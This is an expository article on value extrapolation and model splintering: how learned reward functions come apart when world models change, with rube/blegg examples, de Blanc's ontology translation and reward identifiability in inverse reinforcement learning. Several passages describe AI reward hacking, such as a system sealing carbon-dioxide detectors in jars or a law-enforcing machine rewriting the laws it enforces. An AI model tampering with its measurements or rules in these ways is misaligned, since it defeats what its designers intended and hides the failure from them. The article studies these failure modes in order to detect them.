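# Value Extrapolation: Inferring Intended Values When Familiar Concepts Come Apart

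## What value extrapolation means

Value extrapolation means extending a value, goal or preference from the situations in which people formed it to new ones, where its familiar signs no longer occur together. People have already had to extend the concept of death in this way. *Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), gives a simplified history. Before the twentieth century, people defined death as the stopping of the heart. A stopped heart was easy to check, and the other features of death followed: the person never responded again, and the brain began to decay. As medicine advanced, a patient whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. Doctors now generally define death by the loss of brain function and use "clinical death" for a stopped heart. If they ever learn to rebuild a damaged brain, the definition will have to change again.

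People could revise the definition of death because they knew why death mattered to them. A machine that had learned only the old definition would have no basis for revising it. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI, trained on the old definition, that correctly observes that heart transplant patients' hearts have stopped and arrests the surgeons for killing them.

The same problem arises with concepts other than death. A feature is a property, such as colour or temperature, that a world model (a person's or a machine's working description of how things are) uses to describe a situation. Franklin and colleagues argue that all human concepts, except mathematical ones, refer to collections of correlated features. That may be too strong for chemistry, but it is hard to dispute for concepts like harm or happiness. As long as the features occur together, it doesn't matter which of them the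 definition mentions. When they separate, somebody has to decide what the word now covers, and much of the legal work of parliaments consists of such decisions.

### How a machine learns what people want

A reward function is a rule that assigns each situation or action a number for how desirable it is. For a self-driving taxi, it might assign ten points for delivering a passenger and minus a thousand for a crash. A policy is a rule that determines what an agent, here the taxi, does in each situation, such as braking at a red light. Training usually adjusts the policy until the agent collects as much reward as it can.

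Few people could write a good reward function for a taxi by hand. They would have to assign numbers to a late arrival, a frightened passenger, a scratched door and thousands of things they had not thought of. Engineers therefore often have the system learn the reward function from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system learns from demonstrations. It observes expert drivers and searches for a reward function under which their trips score well. The system can also learn from comparisons. A person watches recordings of two trips and picks the better one, and the system fits a reward function that gives the preferred trip a higher score. Developers of language models use comparisons between pairs of answers, and they call the learned reward function a reward model.

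Either way, the evidence comes from a limited range of situations. A self-driving taxi trained in a dry city may later encounter snow. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it later encounters. Franklin and colleagues consider such shifts ubiquitous and say they cause machine-learning models to perform worse once in use.

A shift would do less damage if the training data fit only one rule, but usually several different rules fit equally well, a condition called underspecification. Stuart Armstrong, the researcher who has done most to develop the idea of value extrapolation, uses taxis as an example. If the passenger arrived alive in every demonstrated trip to the airport, and every car was yellow, the system has no basis for valuing survival over yellow paint. More trips of the same sort would not help, but a good trip in a green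 car or a bad one in a yellow car would.

The learner will still settle on some rule, and which one depends on its inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to prefer certain solutions, often simple ones. Franklin and colleagues describe a classifier, a program that sorts images into classes, which has to separate pictures of wolves on snow from foxes on grass. The simplest difference is white against green, so the classifier may learn that and then misclassify a wolf in a meadow. Similarly, developers of a medical program believed it was good at detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, but later found that it was detecting chest drains. Chest drains treat the condition, so the program was best at finding patients whom a doctor had already diagnosed. When a system that takes actions makes this sort of error, it capably pursues in new situations a goal that matched the intended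 one only in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

### Splintering and extrapolation

Armstrong and his collaborator Rebecca Gorman work with four definitions, which separate ideas that they had earlier grouped together:

- *Model splintering* is the breakdown of features or concepts that were valid in one world model on moving to another.
- *Value splintering* is what happens when a reward function, goal or preference becomes invalid because of model splintering.
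- *Concept extrapolation* is the extension of a feature or concept from one world model to another. In the primer's version, the extension should also keep as much of the meaning as possible.
- *Value extrapolation* is concept extrapolation applied to a value, a preference, a goal or a reward function.

Value extrapolation repairs goals that have splintered. Heart surgery, for example, splintered the concept of death. If an AI system has the goal of preventing deaths, that goal splinters too, and value extrapolation would mean revising it so that it still protects what people cared about. Plenty of concepts can splinter without creating a need for value extrapolation. In AXRP's episode 18, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong pointed out that hardly anyone cares about blockchains for their own sake, so nobody needs to extend the concept of a blockchain to protect human values.

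The change that splinters a value can come from the AI system itself. Armstrong and Gorman consider a system that is rewarded for lowering the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of detectors. Normally the readings track the actual concentration. Once the system can tamper with the detectors, a reading can be low when the concentration is not, and the old reward no longer determines which of the two matters. Researchers call this kind of tampering wireheading. Armstrong and Gorman are content to say either that the concept of "measured carbon dioxide" has failed or that the link between the measurement and the reward has, because they think most labels stand for bundles of correlated features.

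A reader of the definitions asked what splintering adds to underspecification, a concept machine-learning researchers already had. The history of the concept of death suggests an answer. For centuries, "the heart has stopped" and "the person is permanently gone" fitted practically every known death equally well. The concept was underspecified all that time, but this did little harm. It splintered when surgery produced patients who fitted one description but not the other. Splintering also draws attention to the features themselves, since a new world model may contain properties that the old one could not express. Armstrong's formal account deals with exactly that change.

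The difficulty of the repair varies enormously. A car in a new colour is still a car. At the other extreme, the whole picture of the world changes, though even then a concept may have one obvious successor. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of energy, which physicists carried over from Newtonian mechanics into relativity with some changes and a clear continuity. Temperature, by contrast, has two successors, the physicist's quantity (the derivative of energy with respect to entropy) and the feeling of hot and cold, which now belongs to the study of the brain.

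In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, Armstrong (2026) argues that values are harder to extend to new situations than the concepts of physics. Scientists can drop a concept that has stopped being useful, as they dropped vitalism, the doctrine that living things depend on a special life force. But "suffering" can't be dropped from the goal of avoiding human suffering, so the concept has to be redefined and extended, however awkward that becomes. Armstrong adds that unlimited observation and computation would eventually settle how to predict the world, but extending a value involves moral choices that observation does not determine.

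### Honour

Honour is a value that has already split into separate parts. People in societies with a strong honour culture would mostly have felt that it was a single, well-defined thing. A modern definition has to cover reputation, chastity, vengeance, personal integrity, a right to precedence and a contempt for meanness, which have little connection to each other. A person of complete integrity may have a terrible reputation, and most people today would not think better of someone for taking revenge.

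Armstrong asks what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built an AI system and Homer had programmed it to increase people's honour. The system might have spread flattery if it took honour to mean reputation, or kept feuds going for generations if it took honour to mean vengeance. Homer could have defended either reading by pointing to how people used the word in his time. Advising him to adopt modern concepts instead would not help, because the features that make up those concepts will also stop occurring together. Armstrong expects this to happen to happiness once people can copy or modify minds. He asks instead how Homer could best have extended his own preferences as the features of honour stopped occurring together.

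Some values have survived such changes better. One of Armstrong's favourite examples is the American declaration that all men are created equal. The men who wrote it were not thinking of votes for women, but Armstrong sees the suffragettes' cause as a fairly direct extension of their principle, and he counts it as a successful extrapolation. That judgement relies on present-day values, and an eighteenth-century reader might have called the result a distortion.

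### Where the idea came from

Armstrong introduced model splintering in 2020, when he was a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. He had noticed that many proposals for making AI safe looked safe within some imperfect model of the world but became dangerously vague when the model grew. He advised studying the step from one imperfect model to the next directly, without first trying to describe a perfect model covering every possible universe.

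Gorman and Armstrong founded Aligned AI, which launched in February 2022 as a benefit corporation. Its purpose, according to the EA Forum's *Aligned AI* entry, is to reduce existential risk from AI through value extrapolation. In *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, Kahn (2023) reported on the company's work with a video game. Gorman was then chief executive and Armstrong chief technology officer. Franklin and colleagues, including both founders, published their primer the same year.

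The company's current work is less clear. In November 2025 it was still posting on social media, including commentary on OpenAI's finances and a podcast in which Gorman discussed how technology companies keep their models opaque (Aligned AI, 2025). Armstrong has continued the research under a new name, value generalisation. His 2026 sequence of posts, *Value Generalisation Program*, aims for AI systems that stay aligned with human values in situations new to both people and machines. In August 2026 he proposed setting up a research programme or a company for this purpose, without mentioning Aligned AI.

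### Unexpressed values and unsettled ones

Franklin and colleagues conclude that value extrapolation can work by "inferring the true underlying reward function from limited data". This assumes that a true reward function exists and that only data is missing, which is a fair description of many failures. For example, a robot that is supposed to put one Lego block on top of another might learn to flip the block over instead. Anyone watching can see the mistake. The person knew what they wanted but had not fully expressed it, and a little more feedback would correct the robot.

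Other cases do not fit the phrase. Happy people today have a continuous stream of experience and a sense of who they are. Would a being without either of these count as happy? Armstrong thinks the question has no answer at present, because people's concept of happiness doesn't settle it. Whoever extends the concept will have to choose how. Some extensions are plainly bad, such as counting a statue of a happy person as happy, but there may be no correct choice among the rest.

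The phrase is also hard to reconcile with what Armstrong, who co-wrote the primer, had said the year before. He said in the AXRP interview that there is no "true essence of human value" to get to. In an online comment, he described a change of aim, from aligning AI with people's actual but idealised values to having an AI construct values that are "reasonable extensions of human values". The primer's definition of concept extrapolation requires only that an extension keep as much of the meaning as possible, so it fits this newer aim much better than the primer's conclusion does.

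If people have a value but have not fully expressed it, the system should ask them. If they have no settled value for the new case, the system also needs a way to resolve the ambiguity, which will itself involve moral judgements. One candidate is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.

Death can raise either difficulty. Someone who had only heard the old definition would probably say without hesitation that a heart patient who walks out of hospital the next day is alive, and that the definition left something out. The same person might have no idea what to say about someone whom doctors had rebuilt after their brain decayed. Yet the two cases can look identical in a system's training data, because in both, several reward functions fit the data so far but give different results for new situations.

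## How a reward function comes apart when the world model changes

In Armstrong's formal account, reward functions that gave the same rewards in training begin to give different ones when a better world model replaces the old one.

### Models and refinements

Armstrong writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model is supposed to hold. Q is a probability distribution that gives the likely values of some features based on the others. For gas in a closed room, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas. The environments are rooms at ordinary temperatures and pressures. Q is the ideal gas law, which gives any one of the features from the other three.

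The definition is loose because Armstrong wanted it to cover causal diagrams, Newtonian mechanics and general relativity. In all of them, knowing some facts puts limits on others. The features are just labels, each with a range of possible values. Temperature and the frequency of a beam of light, for example, are both represented as positive numbers. Only Q distinguishes them, because temperature varies with pressure and volume in a way that frequency does not. A feature therefore gets most of its meaning from how it varies with other features, and that meaning becomes doubtful when the pattern changes.

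A refinement replaces M with a new model, M′ = {F′, E′, Q′}, that covers everything M covered and predicts at least as well. The van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law by adding a feature, the volume taken up by a mole of the gas's own molecules, which differs from gas to gas. A litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure were one environment in the old model and are two in the new one. A map q takes each new environment back to the old one, here by dropping the extra feature. Every old environment must have at least one new counterpart. The new probabilities, averaged back over the old environments, must also be at least as good as the old ones, judged by a mix of accuracy and simplicity that Armstrong does not specify.

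The map need not cover all of E′. Some new environments may have no counterpart in the old model, and these cause the trouble for a reward function.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong's main example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined someone having to sort two kinds of object. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that don't glow in the dark. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that do. Suppose a person trains a sorting machine while thinking only about colour, so the reward function R counts red objects. The machine registers shape, texture and glow as well as colour.

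A refactoring of R is a reward function R′ on the new model that matches R on every environment that q takes back to the training situations. In symbols, R′(e′) = R(q(e′)). Counting red objects is a refactoring. So is counting smooth objects, because in training the smooth objects are the red ones. A stranger refactoring is

cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red

where each word stands for 1 if the object has the feature and 0 if it does not. A rube scores 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1 and a blegg scores 0, just as they do when the machine counts red objects. Any four weights that add up to 1 would work, including negative ones, because each training object has either all four features or none. The training data fix the sum of the weights and leave each weight free. The difference appears with objects that mix the features.

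| Object | Count red | Cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red |
|---|---|---|
| Red, smooth, dark cube (rube) | 1 | 1 |
| Blue, furred, glowing egg (blegg) | 0 | 0 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 2 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 1 | −1 |

If the machine has a paintbrush, the two functions reward opposite actions. Under the first, which counts red objects, it gains a point for each blegg it paints red. Under the second, it would lose a point for doing that, and would instead paint the rubes blue, which doubles their score.

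The minus sign on red does no harm as long as the old correlations hold. If the machine can see only that an object is red, it infers from Q that the object must be a smooth, dark cube and scores it 1. But suppose that half of all objects are smooth, dark cubes and half are furred, glowing eggs, whatever their colour. Then a machine that can see only colour expects a score of 0 for a red object and 1 for a blue one.

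### Which refactorings count

Under Armstrong's first definition, a refinement splinters R if several refactorings differ on some environment that has a non-zero probability. Adding features therefore doesn't always splinter R. The four-feature model can describe a blue cube, but if the world contains only rubes and bleggs, blue cubes have probability zero and the refactorings match on everything that can happen. Finer distinctions may not splinter R either. Some rubes might turn out to be reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple, so that the machine has to distinguish four colours instead of two. If the redder objects are still the smooth, dark cubes, all the refactorings still match.

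Unfortunately, by this definition the reward also splinters in almost every other case. In a world with a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and a single red, furred, dark cube, "count red" and "count smooth" disagree about that one cube, so R has splintered. One more ordinary rube would also splinter the reward, because "count red objects, except this one" fits the training data perfectly. So would the passing of a few seconds. Philosophers know the problem from Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue", which applies to things that are green up to a certain date and blue afterwards. Every green emerald seen so far fits both "green" and "grue".

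Armstrong's answer is to consider only natural refactorings, which roughly match R on the training environments and are simple to define from R and the new features. The new features must also be simple to define. In his full definition, a refinement splinters a reward function if the function has no natural refactoring or has several that differ substantially.

In the less familiar case, an old concept has no natural refactoring in the new world model. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong suggested the elements of ancient Greek physics as an example. "Air" and "fire" have no real successor in modern science, although the prediction that a rock thrown into a pond will sink still holds. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes the equivalent for machines. The designer specifies what the agent should value, and the agent looks for the matching variable in the model it has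 learned. If the goal is that John Smith should be healthy, the learned model may contain nothing that matches "John Smith" or his health.

### How small steps can hide the problem

If someone refactors a refactoring, the result is still a refactoring of the original reward function. But the result of two natural refactorings in a row may not be a natural refactoring of the original. Suppose objects have only a colour and a shape. In the training room, every red object is a cube and every blue object is an egg, but elsewhere colour and shape are independent.

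The machine starts with a model of the training room that includes only colour, and R counts red objects. It might first extend this model to the outside world, still with colour as the only feature. The one natural refactoring of R is to count red objects there too. When the machine then adds shape to the model, R already covers red eggs and blue cubes, so the machine keeps counting red objects. It finds no ambiguity at either step. If it went straight from the training room to the full model, it would find two natural refactorings, "count red" and "count cubes", because the training labels support both equally.

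Armstrong concludes that a system should check for splintering against a model of its original training environment, not against its latest interpretation of the reward. It would have to repeat this check whenever it discovered a new feature. Suppose the sorting machine learns that all the rubes in its training set contained palladium and all the bleggs vanadium, but that many rubes elsewhere contain vanadium. When it rechecked the model of its training environment, it would find that metal explains its labels as well as colour does, even though neither the machine nor its trainer had considered metal during training.

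### Features that never varied

Labels can't show whether a feature matters if every example has it. A machine that learns about happiness from happy and sad people sees only examples with brains, so the labels give it no reason to avoid replacing people with cheerful robots. Armstrong's remedy, the feature-preserving reward, modifies R to favour environments whose mix of features resembles the training data and to penalise those that would have been improbable there. A world of robots would therefore score badly, however cheerful they seemed.

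Yudkowsky's story of a badly worded wish illustrates the appeal of a feature-preserving reward. Someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie measures success by her distance from the building's centre. The building explodes and throws her body far from the centre. Examples of mothers safely outside houses would have shown that being outside normally goes with being alive, breathing and free of pain, and a feature-preserving reward would favour outcomes that keep all of these together.

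Taken literally, though, the penalty would rule out almost anything the system might do. The date is a feature, and every date after training is new to the system. If all the people in the training data shared some trait, the reward would also penalize anyone without it. Armstrong thinks this version is almost certainly too restrictive to be useful.

He offers two ways to loosen it. Trainers can add examples that vary the feature, such as robots labelled as unhappy substitutes for people, so that the labels determine more of the reward function. They can also specify features, such as the date, that may change freely or stop correlating with the others. A system for treating cancer would need this sort of help, because successfully treated patients recover and live longer, but they also complain about pain and pay more taxes, which doctors aren't aiming for. Each feature that the trainers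 allow to vary gives the system another way to go wrong, and they can't learn from the training data which ones to choose, so someone has to know already that recovery is the goal and the taxes are incidental.

### A reading and the thing it measures

The carbon dioxide detectors fit the same scheme. The old model has one feature, the detector reading, and the reward is minus the reading. The new model has two features, the reading and the actual concentration. These are equal in training, so "minus the reading" and "minus the concentration" are both simple refactorings of the old reward. At 430 parts per million, each gives −430. If the system then seals the detectors in jars of air without carbon dioxide while the concentration outside rises to 450, the first function gives 0, its best possible score, and the second gives −450. The reward has splintered because the two functions now disagree,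 and a system that checked for this would have a warning that wireheading was possible.

In Armstrong's version, the sorting machine uses ten features. Five describe the object's real colour, shape, texture, glow and metal, and five describe what the detectors report about each. The machine may at first learn to maximise the reports. Once its model includes cases where reports and objects differ, it can detect that its training fits two goals and try to determine which one its trainers meant.

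This depends on the right goal being among the candidates, and detector errors can exclude it. If the reward is based on detector readings, the reading will fit it perfectly and the actual concentration only roughly. Armstrong accepted in the AXRP interview that wireheading is always the best explanation of the training data. He believes the intended goal is not far behind, because videos of happy people are much easier to connect with real happy people than with stock prices or the moons of Jupiter, but he had not proved this. If a natural refactoring is allowed too little error, the concentration is ruled out, the reading is the only candidate left, and the system finds no splintering.

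In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard instead makes the utility function depend on the state of the environment that the agent infers, not directly on what it observes. He proves that the agent in his example will not manipulate its own observations. The proof assumes that the agent has matched its goal to the right variable.

A system can also cause the separation through its own choices. In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong considers a machine that enforces the law. During training, the law is fixed or changes for reasons unrelated to the machine. Once the machine is powerful enough to influence the law, it can improve its record by changing the rules it enforces. Armstrong wants extra caution in such cases. He has also hoped for a formula that would identify wireheading without examining values, and in the AXRP interview he put the odds that one exists at about 40%.

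### De Blanc's translation method

Peter de Blanc worked on a closely related problem nine years before Armstrong introduced model splintering. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) describes what happens when an agent's goal refers to one ontology, meaning the set of states and things in its model of the world, and the agent adopts another. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it moves to a quantum model with no reference to atoms, its goal is no longer defined.

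An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people build agents to affect the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. He instead looks for a map φ that translates states of the new model into states of the old one. The utility of a new state is then the old utility function U applied to its translation. The map can be probabilistic. If it translates a new state into either of two old states with equal probability, the new state's utility is the average of their utilities.

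De Blanc finds φ, along with a second map from old states to new ones, by comparing how the two models behave. He translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. A state and its translation should also produce the same sensor readings. Both conditions should hold in the other direction too. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A program then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

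He tested the method on an agent that believes its corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten searches from random starting points, the program matched each end and the cell beside it to their old counterparts. It split the middle cell between the two old inner cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other cell has 0, so the agent still heads for the right-hand end.

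One online critic worried that the translated utility would be too coarse. If a line of ten positions turns out to have a hundred, an agent that wants to reach one end might divide them into ten blocks, value every position within a block equally, and so have no reason to move within a block. Another reader replied that the probabilities in φ can smooth out the steps. This works in the corridor. If the four old cells had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. But smoothing isn't guaranteed in general. The critic proposed that designers supply meta-preferences, which are preferences about what one's preferences should be like, such as smooth or simple.

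De Blanc's φ serves the same purpose as Armstrong's q, but de Blanc gives a procedure for finding it, which Armstrong does not. The procedure is practical only for small models with finitely many states, and it requires the agent to keep the same sensors and controls. It also always produces an answer. If a rube is worth 1 and a blegg 0, the procedure would translate a blue, smooth, dark cube into some mixture of the two and give it a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent would have no sign that people might disagree about the cube. De Blanc also suggested a version of the problem that is much closer to value splintering, in which the designer gives utilities to only some states of a single model and the agent has to generalise to the rest.

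### How much depends on "natural"

Armstrong concedes that his definition is full of caveats. It uses "simply" twice without defining simplicity, and it does not say how close a rough match must be. Simplicity also depends on which features the model has. For example, the same reward can have different natural refactorings in a model with a feature for temperature and in one with a feature for deviation from normal temperature.

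Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pressed Armstrong on this with an example much like grue. The Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer nearly every day, so nearly every day is a new situation. Someone who has always wanted a high bank balance might go on wanting one, but the data fit equally well with wanting a high balance until the blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Filan asked how a programmer would rule out the second possibility.

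Armstrong answered that the second possibility is more complicated, though he didn't want to rely on that. He added that other human values do not suddenly reverse, and that people, if asked, would say they don't want their values to reverse when a blockchain grows. He also thought that odd extensions would tend to cancel out, since for each one that reverses a value, another doubles it. Filan pointed out that the average of a value and its opposite is zero, and asked how the system would know that reversing and doubling were equally odd unless somebody told it. Armstrong replied that this was exactly the problem of induction, which science also faces.

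That is a fair reply, since nobody has a better answer for science. But a scientist who extends a pattern wrongly will eventually make a false prediction and can then correct the mistake, whereas a system that extends a value wrongly may never observe anything that counts against it.

An unnatural refactoring is sometimes the correct one. A reader of Armstrong's account imagined a factory manager who keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The sorting machine should leave them alone, so its reward function should be something like "count red objects, except this one", which the definition of a natural refactoring was meant to exclude. If the machine had a feature for being on display, it could express the exception simply. Whether a refactoring is natural therefore depends on whether the machine's world model includes the features that matter to people.

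Some such assumption is unavoidable. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that without structural assumptions tying new attributes to old ones, two models that agree about the attributes in their data can disagree about attributes outside it. When the data are incomplete, the part of a concept that the observed contrasts cover can still be recovered. With rubes and bleggs, the only contrast is between objects with all four features and objects with none, so the data determine only the sum of the weights.

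Unlabelled data can narrow down the features a program might use. Armstrong gave Filan the example of pictures that each show the same handwritten digit twice, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom one, but a program could sort the pictures by any curve of either digit. If it then sees many unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one, it learns that the top and bottom digits can differ. Pictures in which the left and right halves of a digit changed independently would lead it to other features. Unlabelled data can therefore show which distinctions are worth making, but not which side of each distinction people care about.

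In *Reward splintering for AI design*, Armstrong replaces the yes-or-no test for splintering with a measurement. He scores each candidate reward function by how closely it fits the labelled data and how simple it is, and the scores serve as weights. Let V(R) be the most of R that the system could expect to get if it did nothing but maximise R. For two candidates with weights w₁ and w₂, the measure is

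w₁V(R₁) + w₂V(R₂) − V(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂)

This is the reward lost by having to serve both candidates at once. For example, the machine might make one object of its choice, with the two functions in the table weighted equally. The highest possible score is 1 on one function, for anything red, and 2 on the other, for a blue, smooth, dark cube. These average 1.5, but no object scores more than 1 on the mixture, so the loss is 0.5. If the machine can make only rubes and bleggs, a rube scores highest on both functions and the loss is zero.

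The measure also distinguishes between a reward that has more than one possible meaning and a reward whose possible meanings conflict. Suppose a system gets its reward when customers click to say they are happy with its service, and it later notices that nearly all of those customers smile as well. The reward could now refer to clicks or to smiles, but as long as the two occur together, the system loses nothing by pursuing both. It starts to lose something when happy customers smile but leave without filling in the survey, or when bored ones click at random. Learning more can also unify rewards that seemed separate. For example, a system with one reward for making people happy and another for enforcing the law may discover that its programmers' approval explains both and also covers cases where the two conflict.

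Armstrong told Filan that the formalism as a whole may be too general, since it is easy to build toy examples within it where extrapolation works and others where it fails. He dropped the separate set of environments, E, in later versions, as *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* points out. His slides, *"Generalised" models*, replace the map q with a looser relation that can link environments in both directions. According to the slides, features and improvements to Q still fit poorly into the mathematics, which makes the transition from one model to another hard to understand. This is a serious weakness because he built the formalism to study transitions.

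### Is splintering a new idea?

Encountering a new situation is different from changing one's model of the world. A sorting machine that comes across its first blue cube is in a new situation, but its model already had features for blue and for cube. When it discovers that rubes contain palladium, the objects are the same as before and only the model has changed. Franklin and colleagues define model splintering as a change in the environment, which fits the blue cube, while Armstrong's formal definition concerns a change of model, which fits the palladium.

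Filan asked whether concept extrapolation was meant to handle both new situations and new properties. Armstrong replied that they lie on a continuum, and that his formalism can describe even the smallest step. In the formalism, a new situation enlarges E, while a new property enlarges F. This difference matters in practice. Someone can show the machine a blue cube, but if it can't detect metal, it could sort a million more objects without any of them revealing that its labels might refer to metal.

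Features can conflict without either event. A reader of *Reward splintering for AI design* pointed out that features come in degrees. Something may be an 84% match for a desirable feature and a 52% match for an undesirable one, and a system would have to weigh the two even in a familiar setting. The reader doubted that this was splintering, and in Armstrong's terms it is not, since the reward function can still clearly specify how to weigh the two features.

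It is harder to say whether splintering differs from underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that predictors that do equally well in testing can behave very differently in use. In Armstrong's terms, these predictors are refactorings that agree on the training environments but disagree elsewhere. In the blue cube example, "splintering" is therefore largely a new name for underspecification.

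Splintering only partly overlaps with having many equally good models. *Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) attributes them to small or noisy samples, problems whose structure leaves several answers open, and limits that people or algorithms impose on the search. Small samples can occur without any concept breaking down, and more data would help with them. Splintering belongs with the structural problems, where more examples of the same kind do not help. It also includes cases where no natural refactoring exists, so the learner has no good candidates to choose between.

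In his early account, Armstrong anticipates the objection that a system could handle all this by ordinary Bayesian updating, the revision of probabilities as evidence comes in. He agrees that one can always describe a change of model that way once the new feature is known, but the hard part is working out what to do about a feature that was missing. His example is AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of what it observes. AIXI would move from classical to quantum physics without difficulty, but it would treat the change as one more adjustment of probabilities, with no signal that anything unusual had happened to its goals. Armstrong wants that signal because it marks when a system should become more cautious or ask for help.

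## What a rational agent's choices reveal about its reward function

The sorting machine had labels to learn from, but nobody has labelled most of what people value, so a system has to infer those values from what people do. The standard method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which searches for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour.

Economists have worked on the same problem for decades, for example by inferring preferences from decisions about when to replace a bus engine. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the economists' dynamic discrete choice models and a standard modern form of IRL are the same model.

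How much the ambiguity of IRL matters depends on what IRL is used for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a wrong reward function is good enough for imitating an expert if it produces the right behaviour, but not for finding out what a person wants. Any IRL method needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how choices follow from rewards. No simple model fits real people, which adds to the problem, but the ambiguity remains even if the agent is rational, the model is correct and the data are unlimited.

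### Two doors

An agent stands in a hall with two doors, the left leading to room A and the right to room B. It spends one step in the room it chooses and then leaves the building, which ends the trip. On every recorded trip, it goes left.

Perhaps room A is worth 1 to the agent, or perhaps going left is worth 1. Either way the best policy is to go left, so any number of further trips would fit both explanations equally well. If the builders then swap the two rooms, an agent that values room A will go right, while one that values going left will still go left and end up in room B.

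A perfectly rational agent's choices reveal only which action is best, but a noisily rational agent's choices also reveal how much better it is, because the agent chooses better actions more often. In the usual model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ = 0.9, room A is worth 0.9 from the hall. With the noise parameter set to 1, the agent goes left with probability e^0.9 / (e^0.9 + 1), or about 71% of the time. If the agent instead got a reward of 1 for going left, the figure would be 73%, and enough trips would rule that out. But a reward of 0.9 for going left would also give 71%. The frequencies therefore show how much the agent gains by going left, but not whether the gain comes from the door or the room.

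Inferring even the size of the gain requires knowing how noisy the agent is, because the agent would make the same choices if all the rewards were twice as large and it were twice as noisy.

### Potential shaping

An operation called potential shaping turns "room A is worth 1" into "going left is worth 0.9". It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, which is zero once the trip has ended. If R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, the shaped reward is

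R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The added term works like a loan. The agent receives γΦ(s′) on its way into a state and repays Φ(s′) on the next step. Since the repayment comes a step later, it is worth γΦ(s′) at the time of the loan, and the two cancel. Over a whole trip through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

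Every potential except the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. The total reward for every trip from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best.

Shaping does not change a noisy agent's behaviour either. In Kang's proof, shaping shifts the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount. This multiplies all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels in the probabilities.

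In the building, let Φ be 1 in room A and 0 everywhere else. The reward for going left into room A changes from 0 to 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. The reward for the step spent in room A changes from 1 to 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so all of the reward now comes from entering the room.

### What unlimited data leave open

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how much freedom remains. They assume a noisily rational agent whose noise, discount factor and surroundings the observer knows, and a reward that depends only on the state and the action. If π(a|s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) the probability of arriving in s′, and λ the amount of noise, then the reward functions that fit are exactly those of the form

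r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states and v can be any function at all. Each choice of v gives one reward function, so the observer is left with one free number for every state. According to Kang, the economists Magnac and Thesmar had proved the equivalent result for their own models in 2002.

Collecting more trips doesn't reduce this freedom. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that for rewards built as weighted sums of features, the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of expert trips. They also prove a nearly matching lower limit on the error, so no method could do much better. But their measure of error ignores differences in the weights that don't affect the agent's behaviour. Ten times as many trips would give a more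 precise estimate of the 71% but still wouldn't distinguish the door from the room.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies the changes to a reward function that would leave various kinds of data the same. It lets the reward depend on the next state as well, and finds a further kind of ambiguity.

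| Change | What it does | Example in the two-door building |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward | Move the reward from room A to the step into it |
| S′-redistribution | Changes the rewards for an action's different results but keeps the action's average reward in training | Pay 100 for going left into room B, which never happens in training |
| Monotonic transformation | Keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | Make room A worth 5 |
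| Optimality-preserving transformation | Keeps the same best actions in every state | Fine the agent 50 for going right |
| Masking | Changes the rewards freely for a chosen set of steps | Put a million in a cellar that no door leads to |

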